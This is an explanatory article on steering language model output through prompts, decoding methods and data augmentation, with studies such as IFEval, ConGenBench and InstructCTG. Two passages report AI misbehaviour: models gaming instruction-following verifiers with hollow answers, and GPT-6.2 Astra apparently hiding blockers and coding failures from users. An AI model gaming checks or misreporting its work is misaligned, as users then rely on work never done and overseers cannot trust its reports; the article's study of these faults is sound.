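# Controlling Language Models with Prompts and Data Augmentation, and How Far That Control Reaches

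## What does it mean to control a language model's output?

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. To write, a program picks a token from the resulting distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but also gives some to Melbourne, Sydney and Perth, so a program that picks at random from this distribution will sometimes print the wrong city.

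The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". A prompt is simply text that comes first, so every later factor depends on it.

To control a model is to move this distribution toward texts with a chosen property. Suppose a shop types: "Write a formal notice of exactly three sentences telling customers that we are recalling the K2 kettle. Do not use the word 'defect'." Without the formality, the sentence count and the banned word, the model would spread its probability over recall notices of every length and tone. The shop wants a narrower distribution, p(text | prompt, property), and Bayes' rule shows what that distribution looks like:

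p(text | prompt, property) ∝ p(property | text, prompt) × p(text | prompt)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the probability that a given text has the property. The second is how likely that text was as an answer before anyone asked for the property. For "exactly three sentences", the first factor is either 0 or 1. If three-sentence notices had a fifth of the model's probability, conditioning removes all other texts and multiplies the probability of each three-sentence notice by five. Their relative probabilities stay the same, so a sensible notice is still more likely than a silly one. Formality comes in degrees, so the first factor reweights texts instead of removing them.

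Prompting adds the words "exactly three sentences" to the context without carrying out this calculation. The model then computes next-token probabilities given those words, based on what it learned about such phrases in training. The resulting distribution may be close to the ideal one or far from it.

### Attributes and constraints

An attribute is a property of a text that can vary, such as formality, sentiment, topic or length. A constraint is a stated requirement that an output either meets or fails, such as "exactly three sentences". The two overlap, because a constraint can set the value of an attribute, as this one does for sentence count. A user who writes "be formal" has also stated a requirement, but hasn't specified how much formality is enough.

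Surveys sort these conditions by the aspect of the text they affect. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) divides them into semantic, structural and lexical conditions. The kettle request contains one of each. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "hard" control over structure and vocabulary from "soft" control over tone, style, topic and safety.

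For measuring control, it matters more whether a program can check the requirement. Such a program is called a verifier. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built a widely used test, IFEval, entirely from requirements that a program can check. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of requirement, including word counts, forbidden words and valid JSON. They contrast these with "write with a funny tone", which has no clear standard. In the kettle request, a program can check the sentence count and the banned word, but formality needs a judge.

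Even when a program can check a constraint, some cases are unclear. A verifier that counts sentences by their full stops will miscount a notice containing "approx.", and its programmer must decide whether "defective" breaks a ban on "defect". Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem with a prompt that asked for an email ending in a fixed phrase. A model that put the phrase in bold type had complied, but the asterisks that mark bold made a plain string match fail. They therefore added a "loose" score, which also checks the response with its asterisks, first line or last line removed, alone or in combination, and passes it if any version passes. This accepts otherwise correct answers that open with "Sure, here it is:". It also accepts some answers that exceed a word limit, because deleting a line brings them under it, so they report the strict score as well.

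### From control codes to plain requests

CTRL was the first large model built for this kind of control. Keskar and colleagues trained the 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text, with a tag called a control code at the start of each training sequence. Most codes named the source or kind of text, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or Horror. Training still used next-token prediction, but each prediction was also conditioned on the code c, so the model learned p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c). The user then chose a code when generating text. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 under the Reviews code, and a passage with screaming and a spider under the Horror code.

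Codes of this kind would not produce the shop's notice, because CTRL had no tag for "three sentences" or for "without the word 'defect'", and adding one would have meant labelling training text for it and training again. A code also stands for everything its texts have in common, including features the user may not want. CTRL's sample for the Legal code, for example, reads like a worried forum post about a neighbour and a swimming pool, which would not help someone who chose "Legal" to get formal prose. Web addresses gave users a looser form of control. Part of the training text carried its address as a code, and users could invent new addresses containing a date or a subject, which partly described the text they wanted.

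Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, objected to having to fix the codes in advance and went at Bayes' rule directly. They left an existing model, the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, as it was and let it supply p(text). A much smaller attribute model supplied p(attribute | text). It was either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier trained on, say, positive and negative sentences. At each token the method

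1. runs GPT-2 forward and computes how strongly the text so far shows the attribute;
2. works out, by gradients, which small changes to GPT-2's stored internal states would raise that score, and makes them, usually three to ten times over;
3. recomputes the next-token distribution from the altered states and samples from it.

On its own, this procedure soon produces nonsense that scores well on the classifier, so another term keeps the altered distribution close to the original. In the version that also generated several samples and kept the best, human annotators judged 51.7% of texts to be on topic, compared with 11.1% for plain GPT-2, and rated fluency at 3.52 out of 5, compared with 3.60. The method gives real control with little loss of readability, but every new property needs its own word list or classifier. It can also only follow a score that changes smoothly, so it cannot use a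 sentence counter.

Instruction tuning removed the need for a separate control method for each property. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten plain-language templates for each of 62 existing datasets, trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the result, and tested it on kinds of task held out of training. They also trained a second version on the same data with code-like tags in place of the instructions, so that "Please translate this sentence to French" became "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". This version did substantially worse on the held-out tasks. An instruction for an unfamiliar task is still made up mostly of familiar words, while the tag for such a task is a new symbol. The benefit depended on model size at the time, and instruction tuning made results on unseen tasks worse for their models of 8 billion parameters and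 below.

The underlying difficulty is that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained GPT-3 on answers written by hired labellers, then on the labellers' rankings of its outputs, and called the result InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The InstructGPT models also more often obeyed explicit constraints such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints* (2022) still tested both codes and plain requests, the codes for comparison with earlier work and the requests because real users write that way. Plain requests have been the usual interface since.

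### Measuring control, and how a good score can hide bad text

Constraint satisfaction is usually the main number reported, and it can be measured in two ways. The per-constraint pass rate is the share of individual constraints that a model's outputs meet. The joint pass rate is the share of responses that meet every constraint in their prompt. When every prompt has the same number of constraints, the joint rate can't exceed the per-constraint rate, and in practice it is nearly always lower. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in late 2023, its strict per-constraint rate was 83.57% and its strict joint rate was 76.89%.

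Neither form shows whether the text is any good. "Kettle. Recall. Regards." has three sentences and avoids the word "defect", but it is meaningless. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that current models also satisfy constraints with poor responses on IFBench, a later test in the style of IFEval. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a proper explanation, which three LLM judges (language models prompted to score another model's output) rated 9.33 out of 10. When the response also had to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the constraint but was rated 2.00. Among the frontier models compared in the study, those that satisfied more constraints tended to write lower-quality responses. Some loss of quality is natural when a constraint is awkward, but a response with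 exactly five numbers can still include an explanation.

Yoon and colleagues propose that the cause is a missing factor from Bayes' rule. A verifier estimates p(property | text) but leaves out p(text | prompt), the factor that keeps silly notices unlikely. Training on the verifier's output alone, a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, therefore pushes a model toward any text that passes. Across five set-ups of small models from the Qwen3 and Tülu 3 families, this training raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100 but lowered response quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. When Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for responses whose likelihood under the request alone stayed within a normal range, satisfaction rose less, to 34.64, and quality held at 4.59. This supports their explanation and suggests that part of the larger gain came from emptier answers.

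Predictable text is not necessarily good text, though researchers have long used perplexity as an automatic measure of fluency. Perplexity is low when a second language model gives the text high probability. In another experiment, Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, with no upper limit, and Qwen3-1.7B began repeating itself. Its average response length grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, while the quality of its responses fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

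Classifiers can mislead as badly. Dathathri and colleagues compared their plug-and-play method with a version of GPT-2 trained by reinforcement learning to write positive text. An external sentiment classifier rated 77.8% of the GPT-2 version's samples as positive, but human annotators, who saw them next to samples from the plug-and-play method, judged 13.3% positive.

Someone or something has to read the output, and at the scale of modern testing that is usually an LLM judge. The judge receives the request, the response and a question such as "Is this notice formal?", and returns a verdict or a score. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge semantic, business and legal constraints one at a time, and reports agreement of 0.82 with human experts. In a harder test, *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had people check 6,011 responses constraint by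 constraint and then ran judge models on the same material. About three quarters of the constraints had been met, so a judge that approved everything would be right about three quarters of the time but catch no violations. On a measure that balances missed violations against false alarms (F1, where 1 is perfect), humans scored 0.744, Gemini-3-Pro, the best judge model, scored 0.681, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 0.496. Style constraints were harder to judge than objective ones, which is a problem because verifiers cannot check style.

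Judges also disagree with each other. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated runs of one judge matched 86% of the time but different judges matched only 76%, and some judges favoured whichever answer came first. Averaging many runs of one judge removes the variation between runs, but not the disagreement between judges or the bias towards the first answer. A difference of a few points between two studies with different judges therefore means little, but a fall from 9.33 to 2.00, averaged over three judges, is large enough to be meaningful.

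### What a user takes for granted

A person who types the kettle request assumes that the model can produce such a notice, that it can do so whatever came earlier in the conversation, and that asking for more formality will make the notice more formal. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) call these assumptions reachability, controllability and calibration, and test them with tools from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems.

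Each of these can fail while the others hold. A model might write a suitably formal notice when the request opens the conversation but a chatty one after forty messages of jokes, so the formal notice is reachable, but not from every starting point. Or it might manage both very casual and very formal prose, yet give the same stiff text for "slightly formal" as for "extremely formal", so the request can select an extreme but not a degree. Cheng and colleagues tested language models and image generators and found control "surprisingly fragile", with results that varied widely by model and task.

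## How does a prompt steer a model, and how well can people write one?

People steer a model with prompts by describing what they want, showing examples of it, naming a point on a scale, forbidding things, or criticizing a draft. Each method gives the model different information and goes wrong in its own way, as the K2 kettle notice shows.

### Five ways to ask for one notice

The simplest way to prompt a model is to describe the output directly, as in "Write a formal notice telling customers that we are recalling the K2 kettle." The model's training text contains many formal documents and many discussions of formality, so the word "formal" makes phrases like "We regret to inform you" more likely and phrases like "Heads up" less likely.

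How strongly a prompt should ask for a trait depends on the model's default behaviour. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that this model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests revisiting prompts that say "be concise". An instruction that made a wordy model's notice shorter might make a terse model's notice too short to be useful. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence when they used prompts to change a model's persona, meaning the character and views it displays. The models already leaned one way by default, and prompts moved them more easily in some directions than in others.

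The shop could instead paste in its old recall notices for a toaster and a lamp, each after a one-line request, and then ask for the kettle notice. These are demonstrations. A prompt with several is a few-shot prompt, and a prompt with none is zero-shot. Demonstrations convey things the shop would struggle to put into words, such as how apologetic it usually sounds. An idealised formula treats the property the shop wants, z, as unknown:

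p(text | request, examples) = Σ_z p(text | request, z) × p(z | request, examples)

The sum runs over every property the shop might have in mind, and the examples change how much weight each one gets. If both old notices are formal, formality gains weight. But if both also promise a refund by post, that property gains weight too, and the kettle notice may offer a postal refund that the shop doesn't provide.

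A prompt can specify a degree on a numeric scale, such as "Formality: 7 out of 10", but this doesn't define what a 7 is. People rarely score the formality of their writing, so the training text offers little guidance, and the model may treat 6, 7 and 8 alike. Describing the ends of the scale can make the number more definite, as in "1 is a text to a friend and 10 is a court summons".

Exact conditioning on a prohibition such as "Do not use the word 'defect'" would rule the word out, but a prompt can only make it less likely, and has to mention the word to do so. The prohibition also leaves open what should replace the word, whereas "Write 'fault', not 'defect'" specifies the replacement.

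After reading the first draft of the notice, x₁, the shop gives feedback: "Too stiff, and you forgot to say where to return it." The model now writes from p(x₂ | request, x₁, feedback). The shop doesn't have to define how stiff is too stiff, because the model can compare the feedback with the draft. Reading the draft also reminds the shop of a requirement it had forgotten to state. But the first draft stays in the context, so the model may reuse its phrasing in the second.

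None of the five modifies the model's internals directly, unlike activation steering, which changes its internal numerical states. Writers can combine them freely, and most long prompts in commercial products use several.

### Plain prompts against the older control methods

Most research on controllable generation in the early 2020s instead intervened while the model was writing, as the plug-and-play method does. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) asked whether such methods were still worth using once a model had learned to follow instructions. They assembled 17 task datasets, called ConGenBench, and used some of them to compare four of these methods with plain prompts.

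The methods act on decoding, the step in which a program picks the next token. One of them, FUDGE, trains a classifier to read an unfinished text and estimate whether the finished text will meet the constraint. It then picks tokens according to

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, constraint) ∝ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) × s^α

where s is the classifier's estimate and α sets how hard it pushes. This is Bayes' rule applied one token at a time, which is exactly the calculation that a prompt skips. NeuroLogic A*esque gets s by looking ahead: for each candidate token it lets the model write the likeliest continuation, then checks whether the result meets the constraint. DExperts trains two small models, one on text that meets the constraint and one on text that violates it, and favours tokens that the first finds likelier than the second. Air-Decoding is a variant of DExperts that rebalances the two.

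No program can check for properties such as excitement, so Ashok and Póczos had the model write continuations, asked GPT-3.5 whether each one had the property, and trained a classifier on the answers. They put far less work into their prompts, and did not refine the wording. The zero-shot prompt for sentiment gave the opening of a text and asked the model to continue it and "make the output have a positive sentiment". The few-shot prompts added two worked examples.

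Paid raters then scored the outputs from 1 to 10 on six style tasks, with three raters per output and, on most tasks, 50 outputs per method. The scores below are for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The "human" is the paper's first author, who wrote his own continuations.

| Task | Human | Zero-shot prompt | Few-shot prompt | Best decoding method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxicity | 7.92 | 7.86 | 7.72 | 7.48 |
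| Positive sentiment | 8.04 | 8.11 | 7.69 | 7.53 |
| World news topic | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.72 | 7.21 |
| Sensationalism | 7.24 | 7.20 | 7.04 | 7.18 |
| Excitement | 7.44 | 7.53 | 7.55 | 7.03 |
| Irony | 7.91 | 7.65 | 7.18 | none completed |

The best prompt beat the best decoding method on all five tasks where both produced results. It led by about 0.4 to 0.7 points on four of them. On sensationalism the lead was too small to be meaningful, and the model scored 7.08 there without being asked for sensationalism. Ashok and Póczos also conclude that prompting is competitive with human writing on most of these tasks, but one person's attempts are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Running time favours prompting even more clearly. On the irony task, FUDGE took 14 hours to produce five stories, and NeuroLogic had not finished one after 24 hours.

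Adding demonstrations to a prompt did not reliably improve on the request alone, possibly because the model copied content from them. The few-shot prompt for sentiment included an example about a valley with beautiful plants and animals. In one sample, the model was given the unrelated opening "And ignorance of them contributes" and wrote about the health of the ecosystem and "the valley's unique geography". With the zero-shot prompt, it did not mention a valley, but it wrote that ignorance contributes "to the overall quality of life", which is positive and makes no sense.

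In the appendix, the few-shot prompts for excitement and irony end with "Make the output" and no adjective, so the model had to infer the requested tone from the two examples. If this is not a misprint, examples alone worked as well as the word "exciting" but worse than the word "ironic".

A program checked the structural tasks, where the results were more mixed. Across five sets of openings, zero-shot prompting produced exactly one sentence 88% to 100% of the time, while NeuroLogic did so 12% to 75% of the time. NeuroLogic did better at producing exactly three sentences, with 89% to 100% against 80% to 88%. Prompting was poor at exact word counts, producing five words at most 34% of the time and ten words at most 15%. The wording probably made this harder, since the prompt template expressed every count as a range and apparently asked for "between 5 and 5 words".

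Every method scored 0% on "exactly one noun" and "exactly two verbs". Ashok and Póczos call this catastrophic failure, but a bug in the counting program seems more likely. Plenty of short passages contain exactly two verbs, so even the reranking baseline, which picks among several ordinary outputs, should have passed sometimes by chance. It never passed on any of the five sets, yet almost every output passed "no pronouns". A program that rarely detected any part of speech would produce both results.

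The scores are out of date, since they come from 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, but they help explain why plain prompting became the baseline that any other control method has to beat.

### Can people get the output they have in mind?

ConGenBench tested prompts on a fairly easy task, since thousands of different continuations count as positive or exciting. Users often want a more specific output, and *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) measured how close people get to it.

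They split a user's disappointment into two parts. Suppose the shop would score a perfect notice 10, the best notice that the model can write 9, and the notice it ends up with 6. In general,

best possible − obtained = (best possible − best producible) + (best producible − obtained)

Vafa and colleagues call the first point of this four-point shortfall the producibility gap, because no prompt could close it without a better model. The other three points are the steerability gap, since the model could have written the better notice but the user did not get it to. A benchmark that scores only a model's best or typical outputs does not measure the steerability gap.

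The steerability gap is hard to measure because researchers rarely know what a user wants or the best output the model could produce. Vafa and colleagues avoided both problems by showing people an output from a model and asking them to get the same model to produce it again. The goal is then explicit and the model can certainly produce it, so any remaining difference between the goal and people's results is a failure of steering.

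The main study used ten text-to-image models, including DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers generated 554 goal images from random captions. The 277 paid participants had five attempts to reproduce each image they were given, seeing the result each time and revising the prompt. Other people then compared the results with the goal images and found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They were "very unsatisfied" with 27% and "very satisfied" with only 10%.

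Revising the prompt helped surprisingly little. Raters judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, when chance would give 50%. The figure ranged from 51% for one Stable Diffusion model to 74% for Photon-flash.

Vague prompts were part of the problem, but the model also sometimes drew the wrong image from a prompt that another person could match to the goal. Raters saw each participant's first prompt beside the goal image and the image the prompt had produced, and 54% of the time they thought the prompt described the goal better. By the fifth prompt, this had risen to 62%.

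Vafa and colleagues then tested how much of the improvement came from learning. They gave GPT-4o a participant's first prompt, without the goal or the resulting image, and asked for more detailed variations. They generated an image from each variation and used an automatic similarity score to pick the one closest to the goal. With as many tries as the participants had, this method achieved 52% of the participants' improvement from first to best attempt. With 20 tries, it achieved 87%. Much of what feels like learning to prompt may therefore be a form of best-of-N sampling, which means generating N outputs and keeping the best.

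The study of language models was smaller and used news headlines. Five models from 2024 each rewrote headlines in a particular style. Participants saw the original headline and the rewritten one, which was the goal, and had five attempts to write instructions that would turn the original into the goal. They could not use words that appeared only in the goal, so they could not simply dictate it. The study had 62 participants and 118 goal headlines.

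Raters were very satisfied with about 17% of the results. The average rating was 2.54 on a four-point scale, about midway between "somewhat unsatisfied" and "somewhat satisfied". The last headline was closer to the goal than the first 47% of the time, about as often as chance would predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate at 59% and GPT-4o the lowest at 40%, but the standard errors were about six points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

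One participant's attempts show how revising a prompt can move the output away from the goal. The original headline was a question about what James Gandolfini's son had learned the night before, and the target was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for something like a sceptical scientific article and got a headline ending "Gandolfini Heir's Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination", which is already close. The next prompt added several requests, including one to highlight the artist's "high-pitched voice", probably as a hint at the forbidden word "Sopranos". The model took this literally and wrote about "High Notes of Heredity". The participant kept all the earlier instructions and added more. By the fifth attempt the headline was "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of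 Character", which has the right first name but no longer mentions a critical analysis.

### Skill, and ways around prompting

Some people prompt better than others. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared professional artists with laypeople on two image tasks, one to copy a reference picture and one to depart from it as far as possible, and found that the artists did better. Artists presumably have more words for what they see. David Holtz, who worked on a separate study of image recreation, told MIT Sloan that the best prompters were not software engineers but people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language. In both accounts, the useful skill is description, which has little to do with knowing tricks for AI models.

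Having a program rewrite people's prompts can make the results worse. In *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, Jahani, Manning, Holtz and colleagues gave 1,891 people ten tries to reproduce a target image. Each person used DALL-E 2, the more advanced DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a feature that automatically rewrote their prompts. The rewriting cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%. A program without access to the target image can add attractive details, but it can't check whether they match the target.

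Vafa and colleagues tried several changes of their own. An image model starts from random noise set by a number called a seed, and participants did not know the seed used for their goal image. Letting them choose seeds made no significant difference. Restricting a model to one, two or three seeds made it easier to steer, but only because it could then produce fewer images. A model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable but nearly useless. The restricted models were also worse at matching pictures from other models.

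A more successful remedy had people choose between images instead of rewriting prompts. After an initial prompt, participants went through four rounds, each time picking one of two variations of the current image or keeping the one they had. Vafa and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to decide how different the variations should be, training on 60,000 simulated sessions in which an artificial user always picked the image closest to its goal. They tested the method on 500 people with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For ordinary images, the final version was closer to the goal than the first 74% of the time, against 55% when people revised their prompts, and the average improvement was about twice as large. For abstract tile patterns, which are hard to put into words, the rates were 71% with image selection and 56% with prompt revision.

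People can evidently recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. A writing tool could apply the same idea by showing the shop two kettle notices and asking which is closer to what it wants, but Vafa and colleagues tested the approach only on images.

### Is recreating an output a fair test?

Very few people use a chatbot to reproduce a text that already exists. The shop would accept many different recall notices, and it would not mind whether the model wrote "Dear customer" or "To our customers". Recreation tasks count such harmless differences as distance from the goal, so the 60% figure does not mean that people are unhappy with 60% of what they make in ordinary use. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* distinguishes tasks with a clearly defined goal from creative tasks, where people explore and choose among the results. In a creative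 task, someone who asks for "a beautiful picture" can be delighted by an image they had never imagined. Vafa and colleagues tested tasks with a clearly defined goal.

The headline task also bans the goal's own words from the prompt. Without the ban, the test would be trivial, but the ban makes the task partly a guessing game. In real life, nobody would have to hint at "Sopranos" by mentioning a high-pitched voice, and the shop could just type "K2 kettle". The ban probably explains some of the low satisfaction with headlines.

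In other respects the test is easier than ordinary use. Participants could compare each attempt with the goal in front of them, while the shop has only a rough idea of the notice it wants and may overlook a missing return address. Participants also knew that the model could produce the goal, whereas a real user who fails five times cannot tell whether to try a sixth prompt or give up on the model.

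The comparison between first and last attempts remains valid despite most of these objections. People who could see exactly how their result was wrong made little progress by rewriting their prompts, whatever one thinks of the goals. The ban on words does not explain this, because the image study had no such ban and still showed only modest gains. The results fit the ordinary advice to be specific from the start. *Can artificial intelligence replace your company's editor?* (Petrova, 2026) describes research on business documents in which language models made reliable improvements only when users gave highly specific instructions. Without them, the models often introduced factual errors and awkward phrasing.

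### An instruction written once for every user

Most users never see some of the instructions that steer their model, because the company that runs the product adds them before each request. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that such instructions had fixed a fault in the new models. In two tests, the models had failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. A user who reads that a task is finished may then rely on work the model never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in a section on "blocker deception". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a press report that OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures, but does not name the model used for comparison.

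OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and says that they substantially reduce these omissions. "Tell the user about anything that stopped you" is easy to put into words, and many different reports would comply with it, so the instruction does not have to single out one text, as a prompt in the headline task does. OpenAI could also write it once and test it on many tasks, which a person with five attempts cannot do.

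However, the fix is in Codex's instructions, not in the model, so a company that builds its own product on GPT-6.2 Astra would have to supply a similar instruction itself. Even in Codex, the instructions make silent failures rarer but don't rule them out, so users still have reason to check that the file was there.

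## How does data augmentation teach a model to follow descriptions?

Besides adding instructions to every request, developers who can train a model can make it better at following them. This training requires many examples that pair an instruction with a text that follows it, and writing them by hand is slow. Data augmentation creates these pairs from existing texts. A program measures a text's properties and writes them down as an instruction. The developers then train the model to produce the text when given the instruction.

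Suppose the shop's files contain an old notice: "We are recalling the T4 toaster. Please stop using it at once. Any of our shops will refund you." A program can count three sentences and check that the notice contains "refund" and not "defect". A classifier can rate it as formal. Verbalization turns these labels and measurements into a natural-language instruction: "Write a formal notice in three sentences that mentions a refund and does not use the word 'defect'." The notice is certain to have three sentences because the program counted them before writing the instruction.

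Training adjusts the model to minimise −log p(text | instruction), added up over all the pairs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best possible result is

p(text | instruction) ∝ p(instruction | text) × p(text)

Here p(text) is how common the text is in the training collection, and p(instruction | text) is the probability that the labelling program would write this instruction for this text. This is Bayes' rule again, with the labelling program's instruction in place of the property. Training on such pairs approximates the calculation that ordinary prompting skips, but the model also learns the labelling program's mistakes. If the program labels every text that begins "Dear Sir" as formal, the model learns to begin formal texts with "Dear Sir".

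### From fixed labels to generated commands

Control codes gave each attribute value its own symbol. Zhang, Glass and He (2023), in *PCFG-Based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, replaced the symbols with sentences. They used news articles labelled with one of four topics and Yelp reviews labelled with one of five levels of sentiment, and added a length range to each. To turn these labels into commands they wrote a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that each have a probability. A program using the grammar

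1. picks a sentence skeleton with slots for a polite opening, a verb, a kind of text and an attribute;
2. fills the slots by applying further rules, which might give "please", "generate" and "with a … topic";
3. inserts the label or a synonym for it, such as "commerce" for business or "terrible" for very negative;
4. corrects small slips, such as "a AG news report".

Zhang, Glass and He used a grammar to write commands such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic." They had first tried a neural network, which produced more varied wording, but unlike the grammar it did not always state the right attribute.

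They then trained GPT-2 small on commands from either the grammar, 20 fixed templates or 40 fixed templates, and tested it on 20 handwritten templates that were in none of the training sets. On news, the model got both topic and length right 50.5% of the time after training with the grammar, 45.8% with 20 templates and 42.4% with 40. The grammar helped much more with a version of FUDGE, the classifier-guided method from the previous section, in which the classifier was changed to judge whether a text fitted a command. This version got both right 82.6% of the time with the grammar, 60.3% with 20 templates and 66.4% with 40.

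Commands in plain language also let users ask for a topic that was missing from the training data. When Zhang, Glass and He removed one of the four topics and then asked for it, GPT-2 produced it 22.2% of the time, compared with about 1% without a command. Adding other news collections with different topics raised this to 44.8%. Both rates are far below the roughly 96% for topics in the training data. Some of the failures partly matched the request. For example, a model that had never trained on world news responded to a request for it with sports stories that named several countries.

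### InstructCTG, step by step

The grammar could only verbalize labels that the news and review collections already had. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, instead used software to label ordinary sentences from the web. They applied their method, InstructCTG, to T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that had already been through instruction tuning. It covers five families of constraint:

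- **Keywords:** a part-of-speech tagger finds the nouns and verbs in a sentence, and a program keeps a random selection of them in dictionary form.
- **Syntax:** a tagger records the sequence of parts of speech, or a parser records the sentence's grammatical tree.
- **Meaning:** classifiers label topic, sentiment and political slant.
- **Style:** classifiers label properties such as formality, politeness, toxicity and simplicity.
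- **Length:** a program counts the words and records a range of five, such as 10 to 15.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues made a million training pairs for each family. One of their example sentences is "The information was forwarded to Simpson's prosecutors, but it was ignored." The tagger supplies the keywords "Simpson", "information", "prosecutor" and "ignore". A second program proposes words that could replace some of these in context, such as "overlook" for "ignore" and "message" for "information". These replacements allow two more complex requirements, that the text contain either "ignore" or "overlook" and that it not contain "message". The ban is useful practice because the model might well have chosen "message" here.

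The program inserts these requirements into one of several templates, which begin with phrases such as "Write something with the following keywords". The sentence has 11 words, so it could also go into the length family with an instruction to write 10 to 15 words. To teach combinations, the researchers made another million pairs. For each pair, the program puts as many kinds of constraint as it can into words, picks two to five at random and joins them with "and". The Simpson sentence might come with an instruction that sets both its keywords and its length.

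Half of the training examples have five demonstrations before the instruction, all with the same kind of constraint, or the same combination of constraints, as the instruction. The other half have only the instruction, so the model trains both with and without demonstrations.

Labelling errors are the main risk in this process, especially for rare properties. Suppose that 5% of web sentences are positive, and that a classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 sentences, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 47, so more than half of the "positive" training examples would not be positive. To guard against this, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues trained their sentiment classifier on a realistic mixture of 90% ordinary, 5% positive and 5% negative sentences, and kept only the labels it was confident about. But they scored the trained model's output for meaning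 and style with classifiers of the same type, so the results would not show any mistake that both classifiers make.

InstructCTG met the constraints it was trained on about as often as older methods did, and its text was more fluent. It met keyword constraints 97.5% of the time, compared with 97.9% for NeuroLogic, a search method that was more than four times slower. Its perplexity, where lower means more fluent, was 12.6, compared with 21.8 for NeuroLogic.

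For a harder test, the researchers left political slant, humour and politeness out of training. The table shows the percentage of outputs that satisfied these constraints.

| Version | Political slant | Humour and politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the held-out constraints | 84.7 | 88.1 |
| InstructCTG | 83.4 | 87.3 |
| InstructCTG with a single template | 82.7 | 86.5 |
| InstructCTG without demonstrations | 79.8 | 83.1 |
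| InstructCTG without verbalization | 67.7 | 65.1 |

On constraints it had never seen, InstructCTG came within about a point of a model trained on them. Most of this success depended on stating the constraints in natural language. Without that step, success fell by 16 points on political slant and 22 on style. Wei and colleagues similarly found that plain instructions work better than code-like tags on unfamiliar tasks.

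Zhou, Jiang and colleagues also trained a version without any length constraints and then asked it for particular lengths. It succeeded 82% of the time without demonstrations and 88% with five, compared with 65% for the original T0. However, this version still had some indirect training on length, because it trained on part-of-speech sequences, which list one tag per word and so also fix the number of words.

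### Too many instructions from the same template

Using several templates instead of one improved InstructCTG by less than a point, while the grammar improved FUDGE by 16 points or more over fixed templates. The starting models probably explain much of the difference. InstructCTG started from T0, which had already been trained on many kinds of instruction, whereas GPT-2 small had to learn what a command was from the commands alone. The test for the grammar also deliberately used new wordings.

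Repetitive instructions may also make a model less versatile in conversation. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data for a family of Polish language models. About 44% of it came from existing labelled datasets, which the team converted into questions and answers with handwritten templates. They report that such data is often very repetitive and reduces versatility, so by default they took at most 1,000 instructions from any one source. They report no measurement of the effect, so the limit rests on their judgement.

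The same project found a case where existing text was poor training data. Polish style guides say that the first line of an email after the greeting should begin with a lowercase letter, but many real Polish emails don't follow this rule, and early versions of the models used both uppercase and lowercase. Labeling existing emails can only teach a model the conventions that their writers followed. Fewer than 100 carefully written examples were enough to fix the problem.

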